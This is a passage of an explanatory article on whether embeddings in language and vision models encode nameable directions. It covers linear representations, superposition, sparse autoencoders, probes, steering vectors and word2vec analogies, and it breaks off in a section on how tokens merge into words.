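# Do token and patch embeddings encode discrete, nameable directions such as words, edges or wheels?

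## What a direction in an embedding is, and what it takes to name one

A neural network operates on numbers, so text and images must first be converted into numbers. Language models split text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Vision transformers, which apply the same design to images, cut an image into small squares called patches. The model turns each token or patch into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and the rest of the network uses only these vectors.

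In a common view of embeddings, certain directions stand for separate things that a person could name, such as a word, an edge or a wheel. This view combines several claims, and evidence for the weakest is often taken as evidence for all of them. Separating the claims requires a little geometry and some idea of where the vectors come from.

### How tokens and patches become vectors

A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its fixed vocabulary. A token's row is its input embedding. The word "bank" therefore has the same input embedding in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about mortgages.

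No table could list every possible patch, so a vision transformer computes the vector. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch of that size has 768 numbers. The network puts these in one row and multiplies the row by a matrix learned in training. The result is the patch's input embedding, which has 768 numbers in their smallest model and 1,280 in their largest. The network then adds another learned vector to mark the patch's position in the image.

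Token input embeddings form a finite set, since a table with 50,000 rows yields only 50,000 vectors. Patch embeddings vary continuously with pixel values, so brightening a patch slightly moves its vector slightly, in proportion. Anything discrete about patch embeddings therefore has to come from the images or from training.

Later layers revise token and patch vectors in the same way. Each layer adds updates to the existing vector in two steps, first through attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then through a small network that works on each position separately. After the first layer, the vector depends on its surroundings and is called a contextual embedding. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists cases where this matters. "Ring", "leaves" and "bank" each have several meanings. "The world is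 flat" is untrue as a sentence, though the word "flat" is not untrue on its own. A lookup table therefore can't contain a truth direction, though contextual embeddings may have one. The vector has the same number of dimensions in every layer, but the design doesn't guarantee that a direction means the same thing in layer 10 as in layer 2.

### Points, clusters, directions and single units

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A cluster is a group of points that lie close together with emptier space around them. A direction is a vector of length 1. An embedding's component along a direction is their dot product, a single number found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For example, the embedding (3, 4) has a component of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and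 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 along (0.8, −0.6).

Every embedding has a component along every direction, including random ones, so naming a direction requires showing that the component along it varies with some property of the input. A cluster is not enough to show this. If the embeddings of patches that show wheels form a cluster, we can draw an arrow from the average of all patch embeddings to the cluster's center, but the point halfway along it need not represent half a wheel or anything else.

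A single unit is one coordinate of the vector, and it is also a direction, the one with a 1 in that place and 0 everywhere else (Bau 2024, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues 2022) explains why such directions aren't special in a word embedding. If you multiply all the word embeddings by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the next set of weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, though every coordinate has changed. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything in particular. The axes do become special where a network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. There is then some reason to expect features to line up with units.

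Feature directions often do not line up with individual units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two features that lie along two axes, so that each unit responds to one feature. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Image classifiers have many polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. A unit may be polysemantic only because the features lie along directions other than the unit axes.

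### Writing a feature and reading it back

"The wheel direction" can mean either of two vectors, which Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) distinguish in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. The encoding direction is added to the patch embedding, multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. Taking the dot product of the embedding with the decoding direction, or filter, recovers that strength.

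When all concepts lie at right angles, the same vector can write a concept into an embedding and read its strength. Otherwise, the two tasks can require different vectors. Suppose "wheel" writes along (1, 0) and "road" along (0.6, 0.8), and a patch has wheel at strength 2 and road at strength 1. Its embedding is (2.6, 0.8). The component along the wheel's writing direction is 2.6, which is too high because road contributes 0.6. Taking the dot product with the filter (1, −0.75) gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct strength, and this works for any mixture of the two. The filter points 37 degrees away from the wheel's writing direction and is poorly suited to writing, since adding it to an embedding adds about 1.56 units of wheel and removes 0.94 units of road.

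Different methods recover the writing direction and the filter. Subtracting the average embedding of patches without wheels from the average embedding of patches with wheels gives an estimate of the writing direction. The weights of a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart approximate the filter. According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, many earlier studies did not distinguish between the two and used filters where they needed the writing direction.

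### Four claims in one

With this vocabulary the common picture comes apart into four claims of rising strength.

1. One can read a property of the input off the embedding along some direction.
2. The property is discrete.
3. A short human label fits it.
4. The label holds across contexts, layers and training runs.

A direction can be "discrete" in three senses, and it may be discrete in one sense but not another. The property it encodes may be on or off, so that the component along the direction is zero for most inputs and clearly above zero for the rest. The property's values may fall into groups with gaps between them. Or the direction may come from a finite list. A brightness direction, for example, could be on such a list even though its values vary smoothly from black to white.

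A feature, as used here, is a property that a network represents, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as human-understandable concepts but decided against it, because a protein-folding model might discover a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. Researchers can also try the wrong label and mistakenly conclude that the network has no such feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 2023 in which researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the embeddings of a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Classifiers trained to tell black stones from white were 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when they were trained to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's, because the embeddings encoded the board relative to the current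 player.

A direction in one network is stable across training runs if a separately trained network has some direction that behaves the same way. The two directions can have different coordinates, because we have no reason to expect the networks to share a coordinate system, and the same list of numbers will mean different things in each.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the research behind the common picture starts from the linear representation hypothesis: networks represent features as directions, and the length along a direction gives the feature's strength. In symbols, the embedding $h$ is approximately a weighted sum,

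$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

where each $f_i$ is the strength of a feature and each $w_i$ its writing direction. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input (is there a dog in this picture?). Only the last step, from strengths to vector, has to be simple. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks have good reason to end up this way, because the next layer typically begins with a matrix multiplication, and that can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

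The weak form of the hypothesis holds that some features are directions. The strong form holds that all or nearly all of them are. Known counterexamples, such as the circles on which some models place the days of the week, count against only the strong form. The main complaint of Lee and colleagues is that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can answer that it was not one of the "some". They propose to test the hypothesis only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Tested this way, it holds in some cases and fails in others. One study that they cover found a linear relation between the embeddings of countries and capitals but none between companies and their chief executives, and it attributed the difference to how often the pairs occur together in the training text.

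Theory does not settle the question either. The proofs that training favours linear structure apply to a model's last layer, but in experiments the clearest directions mostly appear in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

Even the strong form of the hypothesis covers only the first of the four claims. If a feature's strength is a length along a direction, that strength can take any value, and the hypothesis includes no claim about whether a person would have a word for the feature.

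### Superposition

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, which seems few for everything that could appear in a photograph. In superposition, the network gets around this limit by storing features on directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so it can store more features than it has dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

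The price is interference, and the smallest useful example fits in a plane. Shi and colleagues place three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. Suppose each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and we read it by taking the component along its direction. A ReLU then sets negative values to zero.

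| Features present | Embedding | Components along w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Three features can share two dimensions and still be recovered exactly if only one is present at a time. When two are present, each reads as half its true strength. A more sophisticated decoder could still recover the right answer, because strengths of 1, 1 and 0 are the only way to produce that embedding from two or fewer positive features. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from the embedding of an empty input. So the scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

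Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one experiment, five features of unequal importance had to pass through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks of this kind never stored more features than they had dimensions. The experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but they don't establish how far it explains large networks, and the researchers wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize.

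When directions overlap, the component along one direction includes contributions from others. A reading of 0.5 along a direction called "wheel" may come from half a wheel, from a wheel partly cancelled by another feature, or from no wheel and a strong feature in a nearby direction. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold above which "wheel" counts as on.

### Sparse autoencoders

If embeddings are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained for this purpose on a large collection of embeddings from another network. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives its two halves in what is now the usual form, an encoder and a decoder:

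$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes an embedding $h$ and produces a code $f$, which is much longer than $h$ and mostly zeros. The decoder rebuilds the embedding from the code. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one atom, a candidate writing direction, and the atoms together form the dictionary. The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the matching filters. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, here in the version that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used:

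$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes large codes, which pushes most of their entries to zero. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The loss can be computed by hand for one embedding, (3, 0.4). The three vectors at 120 degrees serve as both atoms and filters, $\lambda$ is 0.5, each encoder bias is −0.25, and the decoder bias is zero. The embedding's components along the atoms are 3, −1.15 and −1.85. Adding the encoder bias gives 2.75, −1.40 and −2.10, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the code (2.75, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first atom by 2.75 and returns (2.75, 0). The squared error is 0.25² + 0.4² = 0.22, the penalty is 0.5 × 2.75 = 1.38, and the loss is their sum, 1.60.

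One exact decomposition is 3.23 of the first atom plus 0.46 of the second, but its penalty of 1.85 gives it a higher loss than the inexact answer. The inexact answer drops the 0.4 and also understates the first atom, at 2.75 instead of 3, because using 3 would raise the loss to 1.66. Real sparse autoencoders trained with this penalty have the same bias towards low strengths. Later designs correct for it, or drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

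A sparse autoencoder thus returns a finite list of directions and an on-or-off code for any input. Even if the embeddings lie on a smooth curve, it will divide the curve into separate directions. The user also sets the length of the list. Shi and colleagues quote the makers of one large public collection of such lists, who warned that 30 million entries would not establish that there are 30 million features. Researchers dispute whether the directions are the network's own. The 2023 paper cites experiments and theory to argue that a sparsity penalty can recover the true features. Shi and colleagues reply that the theoretical guarantees hold under particular conditions on sparsity and geometry, and that nobody has a general guarantee for the designs in use.

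### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a named property from embeddings. If it succeeds, the property can be read from them, which is the first of the four claims. This does not show that the network uses the property, since even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input linearly readable. A readable property may also matter little to the network's performance. Shi and colleagues describe a study that found single units that detect French text, then switched one off and measured the change in loss, the model's prediction error. The loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

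A linear probe can score poorly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly, so a poor score doesn't prove that the feature is absent. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored on a single line, pointing in opposite directions. If each is present 1% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variation in each, while the best linear probe recovers no more than half.

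Steering tests a direction by adding a multiple of it to the embeddings while the network runs and observing how the output changes. If the output changes as predicted, the later layers respond to that direction, which no probe can show. Braun studied steering of a chat model, Llama 2 7B, on 36 datasets of behaviours such as personality traits. Each steering vector was the average difference between embeddings with and without the behaviour. Steering works on average for many behaviours, but on some inputs it has no effect or the opposite of the intended one, and high strengths degrade the text.

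He computed steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify a unique direction for a behaviour, much less show that the network relies on that direction without steering. To show that, an experimenter has to remove the component from ordinary inputs and see the expected behaviour disappear. The strictest test on the scale that Shi and colleagues propose also requires an account of the features to predict what the network will do in cases that weren't used to fit the account.

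## Word vectors: king, queen and the gender direction

The best-known example of a nameable direction comes from word2vec, a 2013 Google program that learns one vector for each word in a vocabulary. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the word closest to the result is supposed to be "queen". If so, the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen", and one direction represents gender in both pairs. Today's language models learn their input embeddings as part of a much larger network, but researchers still look for directions in them by subtracting one word's vector from another's.

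### How word2vec learns

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways to learn word vectors from plain text. The continuous bag of words model averages the vectors of the four words before a word and the four after it, and predicts the word from that average. Skip-gram predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. For each word in the text, it picks a random number between 1 and 10 and predicts that many words on either side, so it predicts close neighbours more often than distant ones.

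Skip-gram gives each word two vectors, $v$ for when it is the starting word and $u$ for when it is a possible neighbour. Users normally keep only $v$. In a second paper that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a simpler training method called negative sampling, in which the model learns to tell real neighbours from words drawn at random. It estimates the probability that a pair is real from the dot product of the two vectors:

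$$\sigma(v \cdot u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v \cdot u}}$$

Suppose the text contains "the king wore his crown", and the dot product of $v_{\text{king}}$ and $u_{\text{crown}}$ is 0. The estimate is then 0.5, which is 0.5 below the target of 1 for a real pair, so training adds a small multiple of $u_{\text{crown}}$ to $v_{\text{king}}$. If the estimate had already been 0.99, that multiple would have been fifty times smaller. Training also draws a few random words, such as "gasket", and subtracts small multiples of their vectors from $v_{\text{king}}$. "Queen" also occurs near "crown", "throne" and "reign", so training pushes its vector in many of the same directions, and the two words end up close together without anyone giving the program a list of royal or feminine words.

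### The analogy tests of 2013

The king and queen example came from a paper by Mikolov and two other researchers. Mikolov and colleagues then built a large test on the same idea. They listed word pairs for 14 relations, five semantic ("Athens" and "Greece", "brother" and "sister") and nine syntactic ("great" and "greater", "mouse" and "mice"), and joined the pairs two at a time to form questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. The full test has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions.

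Each question has the form "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?" The program computes $a^* - a + b$ and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1, so it depends only on their directions. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so synonyms count as mistakes.

The best vectors, which had 1,000 dimensions and came from skip-gram training on six billion words of news, were right on 65.6% of the questions, against 24.6% for vectors from an older kind of network. With a vocabulary of a million words, random guessing would almost never succeed. Accuracy depended heavily on the training method. On identical text, skip-gram scored 55% on the semantic questions and the continuous bag of words only 24%, though the bag of words did slightly better on syntax.

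Some of the wrong answers were close relatives of the word the program started from. Given copper and its symbol Cu, it matched uranium with plutonium, and given Microsoft and its chief executive Ballmer, it matched Google with Yahoo. Averaging the steps from ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about ten points, which suggests that each pair's step is a noisy version of something the pairs share.

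### The excluded answers

Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that the program discards the three question words before it searches for an answer. Without this step, the search can return "king" instead of "queen". In a made-up example, "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 1.4), "king" is (5, 1) and "queen" is (4.5, 2.4). Then king − man + woman is (5, 1.4), which is closer to "king" than to "queen".

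| Word | Vector | Distance from (5, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | 0.40 |
| queen | (4.5, 2.4) | 1.12 |
| woman | (1, 1.4) | 4.00 |
| man | (1, 1) | 4.02 |

The nearest word is "king". "King" also ranks first by cosine similarity, at 0.997, and "queen" ranks second, at 0.977. The answer becomes "queen" only when "king" is excluded.

For "queen" to be the nearest word without this help, the added step has to move the point more than halfway from "king" to "queen". The two words are 1.49 apart, and the step from "man" to "woman" covers only 0.38 of that distance. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) gives the same explanation for real word vectors, where the steps differ too much from pair to pair to move the point away from the starting word.

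Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often the nearest word to $a^* - a + b$ is one of the question words. He trained skip-gram vectors on web text and Wikipedia and tested them on the 2013 analogy questions, allowing every word as an answer. The nearest word was $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%, which leaves at most 2% for correct answers. Excluding the question words makes a correct answer weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors, though Linzen concedes that a person solving the analogy would also rule them out.

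With the question words excluded, accuracy in one set of vectors was 60%. Linzen then tested how much the offset $a^* - a$ contributed. Ignoring $a$ and $a^*$ and returning the nearest neighbour of $b$ gave the right answer 24% of the time. Adding $a^*$ without subtracting $a$ gave 31%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave 45%. The plural of a noun tends to lie so close to the singular that it is the nearest word after almost any small step.

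The step does contribute something, since the full method beat these shortcuts in every category. The gap was largest for vectors trained on only two words on either side, where accuracy was 53% with the step and 11% with the nearest neighbour alone. Linzen also reversed the questions, for example going from Illinois to Chicago instead of from Chicago to Illinois. This changes only the sign of the step, so a shared direction should work equally well both ways, but accuracy on cities and states fell from 69% to 17%. Many cities share one state, so their steps to it can't all be equal. However, accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, which pair one to one with countries.

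Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder set of 98,000 questions on 40 relations. They found the method works best when the question words and the answer are already close together. It did much better on inflections such as "follow" and "follows" than on derived words such as "home" and "homeless". Excluding the question words can also make a question impossible to answer. If the question is "snow is to white as sugar is to what", the right answer is "white", which the program is not allowed to return.

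The rule against returning question words also affected claims about bias. In one much-repeated result, man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, reran this analogy on the standard Google News vectors and allowed the question words as answers. The answer changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer", and the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "doctor". The original program could not have returned "doctor", whatever the vectors contained. Nissim and colleagues stress that word vectors do encode human biases, but they argue that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

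On the 2013 test, allowing the question words as answers cut their accuracy from 74% to 21%. That is still far above Linzen's 2%, so in some vectors the step does reach the answer for a fair number of words.

The literal version of the test, by contrast, can fail even when the vectors share a common direction, because it requires steps to match in length as well as direction. In the made-up example, the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" point only 20 degrees apart, but they fail because one is nearly four times as long as the other. Rogers and colleagues also cite an earlier study that trained a classifier on many pairs and recovered relations that the arithmetic had missed.

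### Why the steps resemble one another

Word2vec has no rule that tells it to keep steps parallel, so any regularity must come from the text. Levy and Goldberg supplied the main link in 2014, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts: training word2vec amounts to factorizing a table of pointwise mutual information. This quantity compares how often word $w$ and neighbour $c$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For skip-gram with negative sampling and enough dimensions,

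$$v_w \cdot u_c \approx \log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k$$

where $k$ is the number of random words drawn for each real pair. Subtracting the equation for "man" from the one for "woman" removes everything that does not depend on the two words:

$$(v_{\text{woman}} - v_{\text{man}}) \cdot u_c \approx \log \frac{P(c \mid \text{woman})}{P(c \mid \text{man})}$$

Suppose "she" is eight times as likely to occur near "woman" as near "man", and also eight times as likely near "queen" as near "king". Then the step from "man" to "woman" and the step from "king" to "queen" have the same dot product with the vector for "she", log 8, or about 2.1. If the two ratios match for every neighbouring word, and the neighbour vectors span the whole space, the two steps must be identical.

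In real text the ratios agree only roughly. "Queen" is also a rock band and "King" a common surname, and neither fact has a counterpart in the pair "man" and "woman". Each such difference makes the two steps less parallel. This account therefore predicts that the steps will be approximately parallel, and more closely so for pairs that differ in few other ways. The tests broadly found this. Several more ambitious explanations rely on conditions that real vectors seem unlikely to meet. One requires word vectors to be spread uniformly through the space, and another requires the four words of an analogy to lie in a single plane.

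The formula also doesn't explain how a few hundred dimensions can summarize a table with a million rows. Karkada, Simon and colleagues addressed this in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025). They replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation that behaves very similarly in practice and can be solved exactly. The solution gives the vectors at every moment of training, using only the statistics of the text and the training settings.

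In this solution, the model learns perpendicular directions one after another, starting with those that account for the strongest patterns of co-occurrence, until it runs out of dimensions. When it was trained on Wikipedia, each of the earliest directions corresponded to a recognizable topic. Directions for the more abstract relations that analogies need took shape as these accumulated. A gender step can therefore be a combination of many learned directions rather than a single one.

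### Directions found without word pairs

An analogy tests only directions that someone has already thought of. Others are hard to find by inspecting a word vector's separate coordinates because these carry no labels, as Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*. Two groups have instead let an algorithm choose the directions and then looked for names for them.

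Word2vec gives "tie" one vector, although a tie can be a garment, a drawn match or a piece of cord. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had. To check, they picked two unrelated words, replaced both throughout the training text with one invented word, and retrained. The invented word's vector lay close to the plane of the two original vectors. The weight of the rarer word shrank only with the logarithm of its relative frequency, so uncommon senses still noticeably affect the vector.

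They then looked for about 2,000 directions such that every word vector could be rebuilt from at most five of them. Sparse autoencoders perform the same kind of decomposition on contextual embeddings. They called these directions discourse atoms, and each atom gets its name from the words nearest to it. The atoms for "tie" included separate ones near words for clothing, match results and wiring. When they ran the algorithm again from a different random start, most atoms had a close match in the new list. They discarded a minority of atoms that had no sensible neighbours.

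*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) uses independent component analysis (ICA). ICA first whitens the vectors, stretching and rotating the space until every direction has the same variance and no two components are correlated. Any further rotation preserves both properties, so infinitely many sets of axes satisfy them. ICA chooses the set whose components are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve. In word vectors, this tends to select axes on which most words score near zero and a few score very high. The high-scoring words usually suggest a name for the axis.

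They matched the axes of word vectors in several languages and found many that picked out corresponding words. Some of these axes also matched axes from an image model. This is better evidence for stable directions than any analogy test, because nobody chose the words in advance and the vectors were trained separately on different text.

Both methods favour directions that are near zero for most words, which suits topics and word senses. Gender applies across topics, since it distinguishes actors from actresses as well as kings from queens, and neither method gives a reason to expect one separate axis for it. So the unsupervised searches support the idea of nameable directions in general, but they don't show that gender is one of them.

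### Axes built from opposites

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied the subtraction method to the input embeddings of current language models, mainly three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. To build a direction for kindness, for example, they took ten pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled every difference to length 1, and averaged:

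$$d = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\lVert a_j^+ - a_j^- \rVert}$$

Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the embeddings of the two words in pair $j$. Scaling removes the difference in length that spoils the literal analogy test, and averaging reduces the influence of any single pair.

They built 28 such axes, measured where 301 words fell on each, and compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated the same words on the same scales. The correlation between axis and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. At 0.7 the axis accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, and at 0.3 for less than a tenth. Some of the mismatch must come from the survey, since people disagree about ratings such as how kind the word "winter" is. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, including models with 70 billion parameters or more, gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

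Many pairs of the 28 axes overlap, with cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, even though a space with thousands of dimensions has room for 28 perpendicular directions. When people's ratings on two scales were similar, the corresponding directions tended to be similar too, with a correlation of 0.76. Three combinations of the axes accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation in the words' scores, compared with about 11% if the axes had been unrelated.

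Psychologists have found since the 1950s that people's ratings of words also reduce to roughly three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. In Gemma, the main dimension was clearly good or bad, and another roughly matched active or passive. The remaining one ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", which is closer to vividness than to strength. This result covers only the 28 scales that Kozlowski and colleagues kept from the survey's 40, not the embeddings as a whole, and the three dimensions account for only around half of the variation on those scales.

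Because these axes overlap, moving a word along one also changes what the model associates with it on others. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's embedding along one axis by 35% of its length, scaled it back to its original length, and asked the model which of two opposites fit the word better. Shifting "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two axes, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. So the directions do affect the model's answers, but the word "beautiful" only partly describes what the beauty axis does.

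### Counterfactual pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a stricter definition in 2023, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from "counterfactual pairs", which are pairs of words that differ only in the concept of interest, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender.

The definition uses the last step of a language model, where every word $y$ has an output vector $\gamma(y)$. The model turns the preceding text into a contextual embedding $\lambda$ and gives each possible next word a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)}$. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" gives

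$$\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = e^{\lambda \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))}$$

so the difference between the two output vectors determines the odds between the two words. Gender has a direction, by this definition, if the differences for all its counterfactual pairs are positive multiples of one vector. The multiples may vary, so "king" and "queen" can be further apart than "man" and "woman".

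In practice, the vector differences between paired words don't line up exactly, so Park and colleagues tested whether they line up better than chance. For each of 27 concepts in Llama 2, they estimated the direction from all word pairs but one and measured how closely the remaining pair's difference matched it. The held-out pairs matched much better than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. This test doesn't use a nearest-word search, so it avoids the main fault of the analogy tests.

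Xiong (2026) restates a matching definition for contextual embeddings in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. Adding the concept's vector to $\lambda$ must make the concept more probable without changing the probabilities of causally separable concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary without the other. Gender and language are causally separable because each combination of the two has its own word: "king" and "queen" in English, "roi" and "reine" in French.

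Park and colleagues want causally separable concepts to have perpendicular directions. Ordinary angles don't guarantee this, so they in effect whiten the output vectors before measuring angles. Kozlowski and colleagues tried the same transformation on their axes. This reduced side effects but also lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. They conclude that some of the overlap is part of what the words mean.

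The disagreement is partly about how a direction will be used. Something can be beautiful and cruel, so someone who wants to change only one property has reason to make the beauty and kindness axes perpendicular. But people tend to rate beautiful things as kind, so someone who wants to predict those ratings has reason to keep the overlap. The embeddings alone don't determine which of the two is "the" beauty direction.

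### Gender as a direction and as a contrast

The four made-up vectors failed the honest analogy test, but they have a gender direction. The table gives each word's component along three versions of that direction: the step from "man" to "woman" scaled to length 1, the step from "king" to "queen" scaled to length 1, and the average of these two scaled steps, rescaled to length 1.

| Source of the direction | man | king | woman | queen |
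|---|---|---|---|---|
| man to woman | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| king to queen | 0.61 | −0.74 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| average of both | 0.81 | 0.13 | 1.21 | 1.60 |

In every row the two feminine words score above the two masculine ones, so a threshold can separate them. But the highest-scoring word is "queen" in the first row and "woman" in the second, and the gap between feminine and masculine words shrinks from 0.40 to 0.14. The king-to-queen step also lowers the scores of royal words, because in this example a queen differs from a king in more than gender.

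"Gender" is therefore the name of both a contrast and a direction. Somebody chooses the word pairs used to compute the direction, and that choice fixes what it measures. The direction captures more than those pairs, though, because it also fit held-out pairs in the tests on Llama 2. It is not discrete, since the components along it take a range of values rather than being on or off. Xiong models an attribute as a threshold on a direction, but he notes that clean separation is rare in practice and so replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one.

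The label "gender" is also imprecise. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) asked people to sort analogies between men and women into appropriate ones and stereotypes. Its instructions gave king and queen as an example of an appropriate analogy, and doctor and nurse as an example of a stereotype. A queen is female by definition, while nurses are only associated with women. Word2vec learns from neighbouring words, which both definition and association affect, so a high component along the gender direction can mean either.

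## How language models build words from tokens

Many words that would have their own vector in word2vec have none in a language model's token table, so later layers have to build vectors for them.

### Tokens that are not words

Most language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words usually become single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000.

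The tokens that make up a word often mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling", and "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital H and four without.

So the table has no vector for "northeastern", and nothing in the vector for "ort" indicates a compass point. Attention in these models brings in information only from earlier positions, so "astern" is the first position where the network can use the whole word.

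### How the pieces merge

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for signs that models have an inner list of words, separate from the list of tokens. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier then labelled each item as a word or nonword based on which group the four nearest neighbours of its last token's embedding belonged to.

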